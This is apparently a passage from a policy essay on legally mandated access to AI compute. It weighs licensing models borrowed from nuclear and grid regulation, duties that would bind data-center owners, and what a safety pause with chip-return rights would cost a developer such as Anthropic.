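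Nuclear licensing and the electric grid's reliability standards are useful precedents because both made it harder for owners to use safety as an excuse for refusing rivals. For compute, an independent body could set the safety conditions for access, outside evaluators could certify that a developer meets them, and the supplier would only check the certificate. A deadline for decisions would also matter, because a developer that waits a year for approval may no longer need the compute.

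Even if all of that worked, conditions that applied only to renters would miss the developers with the most compute. Google doesn't need a right of access to its own chips, so it would face no conditions, while Anthropic would have to meet them to gain the right to rent from Google. To avoid that, the law would have to impose the same duties on every large developer, including those that own data centers. It would then be a licensing system for frontier AI, and the safety benefit would come from the license. The right of access would only stop suppliers from shutting out developers that had met the standard.

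Even a perfect filter wouldn't slow the race, since careful developers also speed up when they have close rivals. A right to return chips during a safety pause and reclaim them afterward on the same terms would encourage care more directly, but none of these proposals includes one. Anthropic would lose up to $5.7 billion in a 60-day wait if its research chips stood idle. If its suppliers could rent those chips to others at a 30% discount and Anthropic paid the difference, it would lose about $1.7 billion. Suppliers would want a fee, and during a joint pause they might not find enough short-term renters. Developers that never meant to pause wouldn't use the right.
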